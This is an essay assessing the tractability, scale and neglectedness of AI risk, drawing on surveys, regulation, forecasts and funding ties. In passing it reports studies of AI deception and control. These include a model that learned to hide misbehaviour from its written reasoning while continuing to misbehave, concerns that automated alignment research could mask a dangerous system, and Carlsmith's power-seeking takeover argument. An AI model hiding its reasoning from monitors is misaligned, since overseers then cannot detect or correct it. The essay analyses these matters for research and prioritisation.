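The question about difficulty comes closer to measuring tractability, but respondents were comparing alignment with other problems in AI. If better tools had made every problem in the field easier, alignment could have become more tractable without becoming easier relative to the others. Extra work on a hard problem can also be productive if few people have tried to solve it. Still, if the surge had persuaded researchers that alignment was easier than they had thought, some sign of it should have appeared by October 2023. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions a further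 round in 2024, which could show whether opinion changed later.

The surge also did not persuade most researchers that the public had good reasons to worry. In 2023, 55% of those asked thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research, down from 59% in 2022.

### Governments with powers to use

Coefficient Giving wrote in October 2025 that AI progress had increased the political appetite for work on safety. The strongest evidence since then comes from the EU, whose AI Office became on 2 August 2026, in the words of Founders Pledge, the first regulator with "binding enforcement authority over frontier AI". The European Commission, which houses the office, can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market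 access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In an executive order signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump directed the US government to test advanced models for hacking ability before release. Developers are to give agencies up to 30 days of early access.

These measures can make research more useful. Before August 2026, a nonprofit that found a dangerous ability in a model could publish the result and hope the company would act. Now it can give the result to a regulator that can keep the model off the European market. Doubling the effort put into testing may therefore remove more of the risk than it used to.

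The case is weaker for political advocacy. Martin argues that sufficiently capable models force governments to respond "whatever the politics". If that is right, much of the new regulation would have come without donors' help, and the main thing extra advocacy can do is improve its quality. Improvement is possible, since Martin found that regulators still lacked the means to test models well.

### More people to do the work

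Coefficient Giving also points to a growing number of qualified researchers who want to work on safety. Their arrival lowers neglectedness, but it raises tractability only if each further doubling of resources now achieves more. In 2022 Hilton named a shortage of experienced mentors as an obstacle to newcomers. Some of the people who have joined since then can now train others, so each doubling might achieve more than it did before.

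O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, came closer than any of the assessors to measuring the tractability of safety research. Between December 2024 and March 2025 they asked researchers to rate technical areas from a list of 105. Respondents said how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that another $10 million over two years would bring significant and measurable progress in an area. They also rated its importance, defined as whether solving its main challenges would greatly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. Of the 515 people invited, 53 replied, and all but one gave at least one area a 4 or more on both questions.

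That near-unanimity is less impressive than it sounds, because respondents rated about five areas each on average. Someone with an even chance of approving of each of five areas would approve of at least one 97% of the time. O'Brien and colleagues also recruited mainly people who had published in these areas, and such people tend to believe their own subject can make progress. Some of the highest-ranked areas had only three or four ratings, though monitoring AI agents, which averaged 4.22 for tractability, had nine.

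The ratings suggest that tractability varies greatly within the field. Eight areas were rated highly important but not tractable with $10 million. Some involved securing the computers that run AI models, which probably needs larger and longer programmes. Others involved understanding how models reason internally. Hendrycks gave a similar area, transparency, the lowest tractability rating in 2022, so the influx of researchers apparently did not make this work look easy.

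Progress in an area also may not reduce existential risk. An extra $10 million could greatly improve tests of whether a model helps people make weapons, but do nothing to stop a company from releasing a model that fails them. O'Brien and colleagues ran their survey only once, after the surge, so it cannot show whether tractability had risen.

### Better models to study

Improvements in AI models contributed to the surge more than they resulted from it, though the attention also drew investment into AI. The more capable models give safety researchers real examples of problems that people had only predicted, and can do some of the research.

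Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how well AI agents could do such research. They chose ten failures that existing tests can measure, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small open model. For up to 48 hours, the agents read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and used the score to plan the next attempt. The agents could not have the small model imitate a stronger one, and a method failed if it made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

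For all ten failures, the leading method improved the model's score on a test that the agents had never seen. The gains also held in models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The improvements were partial. In two comparisons on giving in to users' beliefs, the complete system closed about 23% and 29% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers to propose methods, with up to eight hours for each idea. The researchers' ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But five agents, at about $4 an hour each, cost around $130 for 6.4 hours, compared with up to $1,200 for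 one researcher's eight hours. Neither figure includes the computing power for training.

This is good evidence that money can now buy faster progress on measurable failures. It is less encouraging for people who hope to contribute research ideas, because the 30 further runs that Chen and colleagues started from a human idea did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. In this kind of work, better models may have made extra funding more valuable and extra researchers less so, although people still have to decide which failures matter and build the tests.

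In another experiment, a somewhat less capable model, Claude Sonnet 5, produced training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. This suggests the approach can work on advanced models as well as small ones, though Sonnet had been optimising for that audit.

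The hardest parts of alignment may not benefit as much. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that nobody can safely give a very advanced AI the chance to do serious harm and wait to see what it does. Researchers have to judge its safety from indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. People often misjudge such evidence, and training AI agents to produce research that people approve of can leave mainly the errors that people fail to notice. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, the successor to the safety institute founded in 2023, therefore worry that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe.

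Combining many results may not remove the danger. Suppose each of three tests has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model. The chance that all three miss it is one in 1,000 if their errors are independent, but one in 10 if they share the same blind spot. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-generated research to have more shared blind spots than human research, because copies of one model have the same training.

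Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to research that is hard to check. They also expect that alignment may improve more slowly than AI's other abilities, for which feedback is easier to get. Faster research would then help capabilities researchers more than safety researchers.

### Less time, more rivalry

Progress in AI gave researchers better models but also left them less time. In Grace and colleagues' 2022 survey, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060, a date that had moved by only one year since the 2016 survey. In the 2023 survey, the date was 2047.

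Shorter timelines make some work less tractable and other work more so. They do most harm to work that has to happen in sequence. If a solution needs six discoveries, each building on the last and taking five years, a field with 38 years can finish, but one with 24 years cannot, however many people join. But research on today's systems is more likely to remain relevant if powerful AI arrives soon, as Karnofsky argued in 2016. 80,000 Hours now makes a similar argument about systems that might arrive before 2030.

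Competition between companies makes safety methods harder to put into practice. 80,000 Hours notes that even a company that sincerely wants to reduce the total risk may race ahead because it thinks its rivals are more reckless. The surge of attention in 2023 may have intensified this competition. Sjlver, commenting on Hilton's profile in 2022, warned that forecasts of powerful AI create excitement and increase investment. Investors who hear that machines may soon outperform people also learn how much those machines could be worth. ChatGPT's commercial success was probably a much stronger reason to invest.

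Political support has also proved reversible. President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The British and American AI safety institutes both dropped "safety" from their names that year. Founders Pledge reports that support for the UK's institute has weakened under the current government, and warns that what took years to build could quickly disappear. Advocates then have to spend money defending what they have already won, which can be worthwhile but leaves less for new measures.

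Outside the EU, much still depends on what companies agree to do. The British and American institutes test models before release only with the developers' cooperation. A better test for manipulation achieves little at a company that has not promised to use it, and Founders Pledge reports that Google is the only major developer whose published safety framework tracks manipulation as a dangerous ability.

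### How to tell whether a doubling achieves more

Tractability ratings concern the share of the problem that a doubling of effort would solve, so more laws, researchers and experiments do not by themselves mean higher tractability. If a field doubles once and removes 1% of the risk, then doubles three more times and removes another 3%, it has made three times as much progress in the second period although tractability has not changed. The AI risk field grew from 300 people in 2022 to a few thousand by 2025, which is roughly three doublings, so it should have achieved much more even if tractability had stayed the same.

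Some of the extra activity also duplicates other work. When Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model, dozens of safety and governance organisations separately tracked the news, decided whether to respond and wrote their own statements. Martin says this led to duplicated effort, missed opportunities and contradictory messages.

Meanwhile the problem may be growing. Bowkis and colleagues expect more capable systems to have more ways to misbehave, which gives researchers more to test and prevent. If the numbers of solved and unsolved problems both double, the share solved stays the same.

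A measured failure can become rarer without the danger falling. 80,000 Hours cites work at OpenAI in which researchers penalised a model for thinking about misbehaviour in its written reasoning. The model learned to hide such thoughts but kept misbehaving, so counting only the written thoughts would have made the training look successful.

Researchers could measure tractability by following a fixed set of serious failures through successive generations of models. They would record how much effort went into fixing each failure and how far its rate fell on tests that developers had not seen. If doubling the effort cut the rate by 10% in one generation and by 20% in a later one, tractability would have doubled for those failures. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes tracking progress with clear metrics and treats remedies that keep working as models grow as evidence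 that alignment is relatively easy. The remedies that Chen and colleagues' agents found meet that standard over a modest range of model sizes.

Such a record would need consistent tests, which the field often lacks. The same model can get different scores on the same test because testers do not record the conditions, as Founders Pledge explains in its description of a grant for a dashboard of comparable results. Researchers would also have to check whether good scores predicted good behaviour in actual use. Even then, the record would cover only failures somebody had thought to test for.

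The benefit of a policy has to be measured against what would have happened without it. If a regulator makes a company fix a model, the benefit depends on whether the company would have fixed it anyway, and the advocates' share of that benefit depends on whether the regulator would have had its powers without their advocacy. Nobody can observe either alternative directly, though comparing similar models released inside and outside the EU would give some indication.

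No published work shows that doubling spending would now solve roughly 18% of the problem, the share needed to restore AI risk's 2017 score with the 2025 budget. Assessors could start by asking the same experts every year, including sceptics, what share of the risk a doubling would remove. They could also check predictions experts have already made. O'Brien and colleagues asked about a two-year period that ends in early 2027, and by then some of the 105 areas will have received an extra $10 million. If the areas experts rated as tractable have made no more progress for the money than the rest, their judgments of tractability deserve little weight.

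## Where the assessors agree and differ, and how independent they are

All the organisations that have rated AI risk recommend working on it. Their agreement counts for more if they rated the same thing and reached their views independently. The 2019 row in the table below follows Founders Pledge's *Existential risk summary*, a condensed version of Halstead's study. A dash means the assessor published no rating on that criterion.

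| Assessor | Year | Scale | Tractability | Neglectedness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 2016 | "Extremely high"; at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years | "Reasonable" | "High" | Conversations with advisers and AI researchers |
| 80,000 Hours | 2017 | 15 of 16; 1–10% risk of a serious catastrophe within 100 years | 4 of 8 | 8 of 12 | Interviews, a survey and a budget estimate |
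| Founders Pledge | 2019 | Over 1% for all catastrophic risks together | — | "Highly neglected" | Expert surveys and its own reading |
| Giving What We Can | 2021 | Possibly existential, no probability | Too early to say | Neglected | Mainly Open Philanthropy's and Founders Pledge's work |
| 80,000 Hours | 2022 | About 10% risk of an existential catastrophe within 100 years | "Moderately tractable" | "Very neglected" | Other people's estimates and a staff count |
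| Founders Pledge | 2024 | Possibly catastrophic, no probability | — | Neglected by companies and governments | A 140-page report |
| 80,000 Hours | 2025 | Possibly existential, no probability of its own | "Tractable" | "Neglected" | Outside forecasts and published research |
| Coefficient Giving | 2025–2026 | — | "More tractable", for experimental research | "Profoundly underfunded" | Ten years of grants |
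| Sandberg | undated | Third, after nuclear war and biotechnology | — | Hardly anyone studying it | His own rough judgment |
| Longview Philanthropy | undated | 14% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if machines outperform people at every task | — | — | A 2022 survey of AI researchers |

No assessor in the table calls the scale of AI risk small, and only Sandberg ranks other dangers above AI. But only 80,000 Hours has given its own probability of an AI catastrophe, and it stopped doing so in 2025. Every assessor who rated neglectedness called AI risk neglected, though some kept doing so while the field's budget grew more than a hundredfold.

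The assessors agree least on tractability. Four rows have no rating, Townsend thought it was too early to say whether the problem could be solved, and Coefficient Giving's recent upgrade covers only one kind of research. None calls the problem intractable, but an organisation that thought so would have had little reason to publish advice on it.

### Four measures of scale

Karnofsky, Wiblin and Hilton all used the figure of 10%, but Karnofsky applied it to the arrival of transformative AI, Wiblin to a serious catastrophe and Hilton to an existential one. Halstead's 1% covers AI and three other dangers together.

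A 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute gives a rough idea of how much the probabilities of such events differ. The participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting mostly political and economic events. Rose Hadshar summarised the AI results with the institute. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%.

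Both groups therefore thought extinction was a quarter to a sixth as likely as the lesser catastrophe. If the same ratio held for Wiblin's "serious catastrophe", the 2017 scale score would fall from 15 to between 13.5 and 13.8. It would fall less if some catastrophes short of extinction permanently ruined humanity's prospects.

Karnofsky's 2016 figure did not include the chance that transformative AI leads to a catastrophe, but a colleague later estimated the risk of one. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided the danger into six claims about the period up to 2070:

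1. People become able to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power.
2. They have strong incentives to build them.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do seek it but still look attractive to use.
4. Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
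5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith estimated the probability of each of the six claims on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the total risk. The total was about 5% in April 2021, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. If all six claims were equally likely, each would need a probability of 61% to produce a total of 5%, and 68% to produce 10%. A small increase in each probability is therefore enough to double the total risk, and Carlsmith calls the estimate highly unstable.

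The estimates' different time limits matter less than the different outcomes they count. At a constant yearly rate, a 5% risk over the 49 years to 2070 becomes about 10% over a century, which adds 0.6 points to the scale score. That would put Carlsmith's first estimate level with Hilton's, even though Carlsmith counted only catastrophes caused by AI systems that seek power.

### What the spread is worth in points

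Most of the outside estimates of existential risk can be scored on 80,000 Hours' old scale, where 1% scores 14 and 10% scores 16. The table includes the 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose answers appear in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. It also includes a Forecasting Research Institute project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The "concerned" participants were all experts in the field, and most of the "sceptical" ones were superforecasters.

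| Forecasters | Outcome | Probability | Scale score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | 5% | 15.4 |
| Carlsmith, 2022 | The same | over 10% | over 16 |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 15.0 |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | The same | 0.38% | 13.2 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment, no date | 5% (median) | 15.4 |
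| Superforecasters who discussed Carlsmith's argument, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | 1% | 14.0 |
| Concerned participants | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 16.6 |
| Sceptical participants | The same | 0.12% | 12.2 |

The concerned and sceptical participants' estimates are 4.4 points apart, more than the four points at which 80,000 Hours felt reasonably confident in a ranking. With the budget donors expect for 2026 and Wiblin's tractability score, this difference determines whether AI ranks above or below health in poor countries. The concerned group's estimate gives AI a total of 24.1, about three points above the most generous score for health in poor countries, while the sceptical group's gives 19.7, which is below that score.

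Individual views vary far more. 80,000 Hours reports that the researchers who reviewed Carlsmith's argument in 2021 gave estimates from 0.00002% to more than 77%, a range of 13 points. How researchers ask the question also affects the estimates. When the tournament's organisers asked the general public about the same existential risk with a different format and different examples, the median estimate fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a drop of nearly 12 points.

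Discussion has done little to narrow the gap. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side in the tournament persuaded the other much in four months, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The superforecasters who studied Carlsmith's argument as a team raised their estimate from 0.3% to 1%, which was still a tenth of his revised figure.

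Track records don't show whether the experts or the superforecasters are closer to the truth about extinction risk either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 of the short-term forecasts by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate. Both had underestimated AI progress. This is some reason to think the superforecasters' extinction forecast was too low, because it more than quadrupled when they assumed that human-level or transformative AI would arrive by 2070. But nobody has tested whether either group can forecast events 80 years away.

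The newest estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey conducted in May and June 2026. Respondents estimated how likely AI was to kill more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert gave a 2% chance of this happening by 2100 if AI progress is slow until 2030, and 10% if it is rapid, a fivefold difference that equals 1.4 points.

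Even the higher figure is slightly below the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022 without any condition. The panels were different, so the comparison doesn't show that experts have become less worried. But it also doesn't support 80,000 Hours' view that the risk has probably risen. Showing a rise would require surveying the same people over time.

The institute has done that for AI's expected impact, though not for its danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where 8 stands for a technology like electricity and 9 for one like agriculture. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups roughly halved because the superforecasters' average rose more.

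The 2026 risk survey also helps estimate AI's share of Halstead's combined figure. The median expert attributed about 30% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is slow, and 67% if it is rapid. At those shares, AI would account for between 0.3 and 0.7 percentage points of Halstead's 1% minimum. That is compatible with Wiblin's range but could also fit a risk several times lower.

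### If later risks stay high

A scale score also depends on how much good avoiding extinction does. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad challenges people who believe both that existential risk is very high, say 20% this century, and that reducing it has astronomical value. A species that faces a 20% risk in every century will probably not last long, so saving it once secures only a short future.

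Thorstad starts with a model in which each century of human existence has the value v and carries the same extinction risk r. The expected value of the future is v(1 − r) ÷ r, which comes to four centuries if r is 20%, and to almost a thousand if it is 0.1%. Suppose somebody reduces this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves all later risks as they are. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r, and surviving it is worth v ÷ r, so the gain is:

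(f × r) × (v ÷ r) = f × v

Halving a 20% risk does exactly as much good as halving a 2% risk, because the size of the risk cancels out. Even removing this century's risk entirely is worth only one century of human existence.

Thorstad then makes the model more favourable to longtermists. If each century is worth more than the last by a constant amount, cutting this century's risk by 10% when it is 20% is still worth only half as much as the present century. If value grows with the square of time, the cut is worth 4.5 centuries. The same proportional cut would be worth nearly 50,000 centuries if the risk were 0.2%, so pessimism about risk lowers the value of the cut even more when value grows faster. Reducing a 20% risk by 10% in every future century is also worth only five-ninths of a century.

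Longtermists' best reply to the argument is that humanity is in a "time of perils", with high risk for a few centuries and very low risk afterwards. Surviving the dangerous period would then secure an enormous future. Thorstad thinks the evidence for such a drop in risk is weak.

80,000 Hours' old rubric is less vulnerable than this suggests, because it never gave the future an astronomical value. It treated a 1% cut in extinction risk as equal to saving a billion healthy years of life annually. Over a century, with eight billion people alive, that is an eighth of all the years people live. Avoiding certain extinction would be worth 100 times as much, or 12.5 centuries of life for that population, which matches Thorstad's first model at a risk of 8% per century. At 20% per century, the model gives five centuries, and AI's scale score falls by 0.8 points.

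That result fits Arden Koehler's reply to the objection. She said that reducing existential risk is still very valuable but probably not astronomically so, and that people therefore cannot ignore every other consideration when they set priorities. The university teacher who had raised the objection thought it was more damaging than Koehler allowed, especially to estimates of what a single project or career can achieve.

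*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* goes further than Koehler, arguing that even if reducing extinction risk is worth 100 times less than longtermists assumed, it still easily beats short-term causes. This argument works for someone who started with an astronomical estimate of that value. But on the rubric, a factor of 100 is four points, more than AI's recalculated lead over health with the 2025 budget.

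The same essay's better argument is that Thorstad's conclusion requires near certainty that risk will never fall close to zero. Suppose there is a 99% chance that risk stays at 20% per century and a 1% chance that it drops to 0.01% after this one. Surviving this century is then worth about 105 centuries instead of five, and nearly all of that value comes from the 1% chance. A one-in-a-million chance of the same drop would add almost nothing. The dispute therefore depends on how unlikely a lasting drop is, and having only weak evidence for one doesn't justify odds of a million to one against it.

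*Extinction risk and longtermism* replies that even a constant risk may be much lower than 0.1% a year (about 10% a century). That would make the future longer and each percentage point of risk reduction more valuable. But the risk from AI is part of the total, so an assessor who assumes a low total when valuing the future must also assume a low risk from AI.

### Shared methods, people and money

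The assessors shared many tools and colleagues. 80,000 Hours based its scoring on Open Philanthropy's criteria and had help from the Future of Humanity Institute. A mistake in the framework, such as counting the same facts under two criteria, could therefore bias several ratings in the same direction.

In a 2019 study for Founders Pledge, Halstead thanks 11 people for their comments. Six of them worked at Open Philanthropy, 80,000 Hours or the Future of Humanity Institute, and others came from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and two Cambridge centres. Open Philanthropy's staff also helped with the study's recommendations, and Halstead refers readers to Wiblin's 2017 profile for recent developments in AI safety.

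Carlsmith contributed to the work of three assessors. He was one of the 11 commenters, he wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, and 80,000 Hours drew on that report for much of its current profile.

Vasco Grilo pointed out that the six outside advisers 80,000 Hours named on its website all had close ties to effective altruism and longtermism. They included Toby Ord, whom Townsend relied on for the claim that AI risk is existential, and Gregory Lewis, who had commented on Halstead's study. Koehler answered that 80,000 Hours also consults many people it doesn't list. She said a lack of contacts with the right expertise limits whom it consults more than disagreement about values does, though people who share its values tend to be keener to help.

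Open Philanthropy also funds two of the other assessors:

| Recipient | Years | Known grants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 2017–2024 | Nine awards, plus one from 2019 not included in the total | about $27 million |
| Founders Pledge | 2016–2020 | Three awards | about $7.8 million |

Open Philanthropy's awards to 80,000 Hours grew from $1.1 million in 2017 to about $11 million in 2023, and it added $6.6 million in October 2024. Its largest known award to Founders Pledge, described in *Founders Pledge — General Support (2018)*, was $5.2 million over three years. Founders Pledge disclosed the funding in its 2019 summary and said the grants were unrelated to its recommendations.

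There is no sign that Open Philanthropy paid for a particular rating. 80,000 Hours ranked AI first in 2016, before the earliest of these grants. Open Philanthropy (2017) also publicly criticised some of 80,000 Hours' documents as "salesy" and said they claimed too much credit for people's career changes.

The funding can still affect which opinions people hear. Open Philanthropy made its later grants to 80,000 Hours from a programme for building the field of global catastrophic risk reduction. An adviser that moved AI far down its list of priorities would have been a weaker candidate for that money. The funder could therefore help like-minded assessors grow without asking any of them to change their assessments.

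### What their agreement can show

When assessors share sources, they can also share mistakes. If k assessors are equally reliable and the correlation between their errors is ρ, their average is as informative as that of this many independent assessors:

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Four assessors whose ratings have a correlation of 0.5 provide as much evidence as 1.6 independent assessors, and with a correlation of 0.8 they provide as much as about 1.2. Nobody has measured the correlation among these assessors, but Giving What We Can's rating adds little to the two it was based on, and the others overlap enough that four matching verdicts should count as far fewer than four independent ones.

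None of this shows that the verdict is wrong. People who find an argument convincing often go to work on the problem, where they get to know one another and apply for the same grants. Readers can also judge a published argument without trusting its author. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith recalls that his team wanted to explain Open Philanthropy's views well enough that a thoughtful person who distrusted its staff could find the errors. His six probabilities meet that aim much better than the private conversations that Karnofsky relied on in 2016.

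Shared sources and friendships make assessors inside the network less likely to disagree, so their disagreements are more informative than their agreement. Townsend's doubts about tractability and Sandberg's decision to rank AI third therefore deserve extra weight.

### Lower ratings from outside

No organisation outside this network is known to have rated AI risk on all three criteria and placed it low. Some outsiders instead reject the premise that future AI systems will be agents with goals of their own. 80,000 Hours cites *AI as Normal Technology*, in which Narayanan and Kapoor predict that these systems will be tools under human control. If they are right, Carlsmith's third and fourth claims are much less likely to be true, but they give no probability for their prediction, so it can't be placed on the scale.

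The tournament's superforecasters are the best available outside check on the ratings of scale. Only 9% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 42% of the experts, and their estimate of extinction risk was an eighth of the AI experts'. Some of that difference may come from knowledge of AI rather than social ties. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, found that many of the others suspected recent AI progress was hype, and he could not get them to look closely at why he disagreed.

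The superforecasters were not completely independent either. The organisers gave participants a list of seven earlier forecasts and surveys. Several came from people connected to effective altruism, and four put the risk at 5%. A participant who started from that figure and adjusted it downwards might have given a much lower answer without the list.

Surveys of people already interested in the subject can err in the other direction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave an average estimate of 50.5% before the speakers began, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers in 2023. Slightly different wording and the gap of more than two years may partly explain the difference, but the attendees had also chosen to spend their time on AI risk, much as assessors choose their subject.

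Despite the superforecasters' low estimate, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among several catastrophic risks. But when asked to imagine dividing $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks, the superforecasters put nuclear war first and AI second in the final survey. Sandberg had made the same distinction between humanity's priorities and those of a few extra researchers.

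This is the strongest outside support for giving AI priority, because it comes from people who put the chance of extinction at 0.38%. But they were choosing only among catastrophic risks, so their answers can't show whether the $10,000 would have done more good against malaria. They also answered in 2022, and donors expect to give AI safety 37 times as much in 2026 as the field had in 2020.
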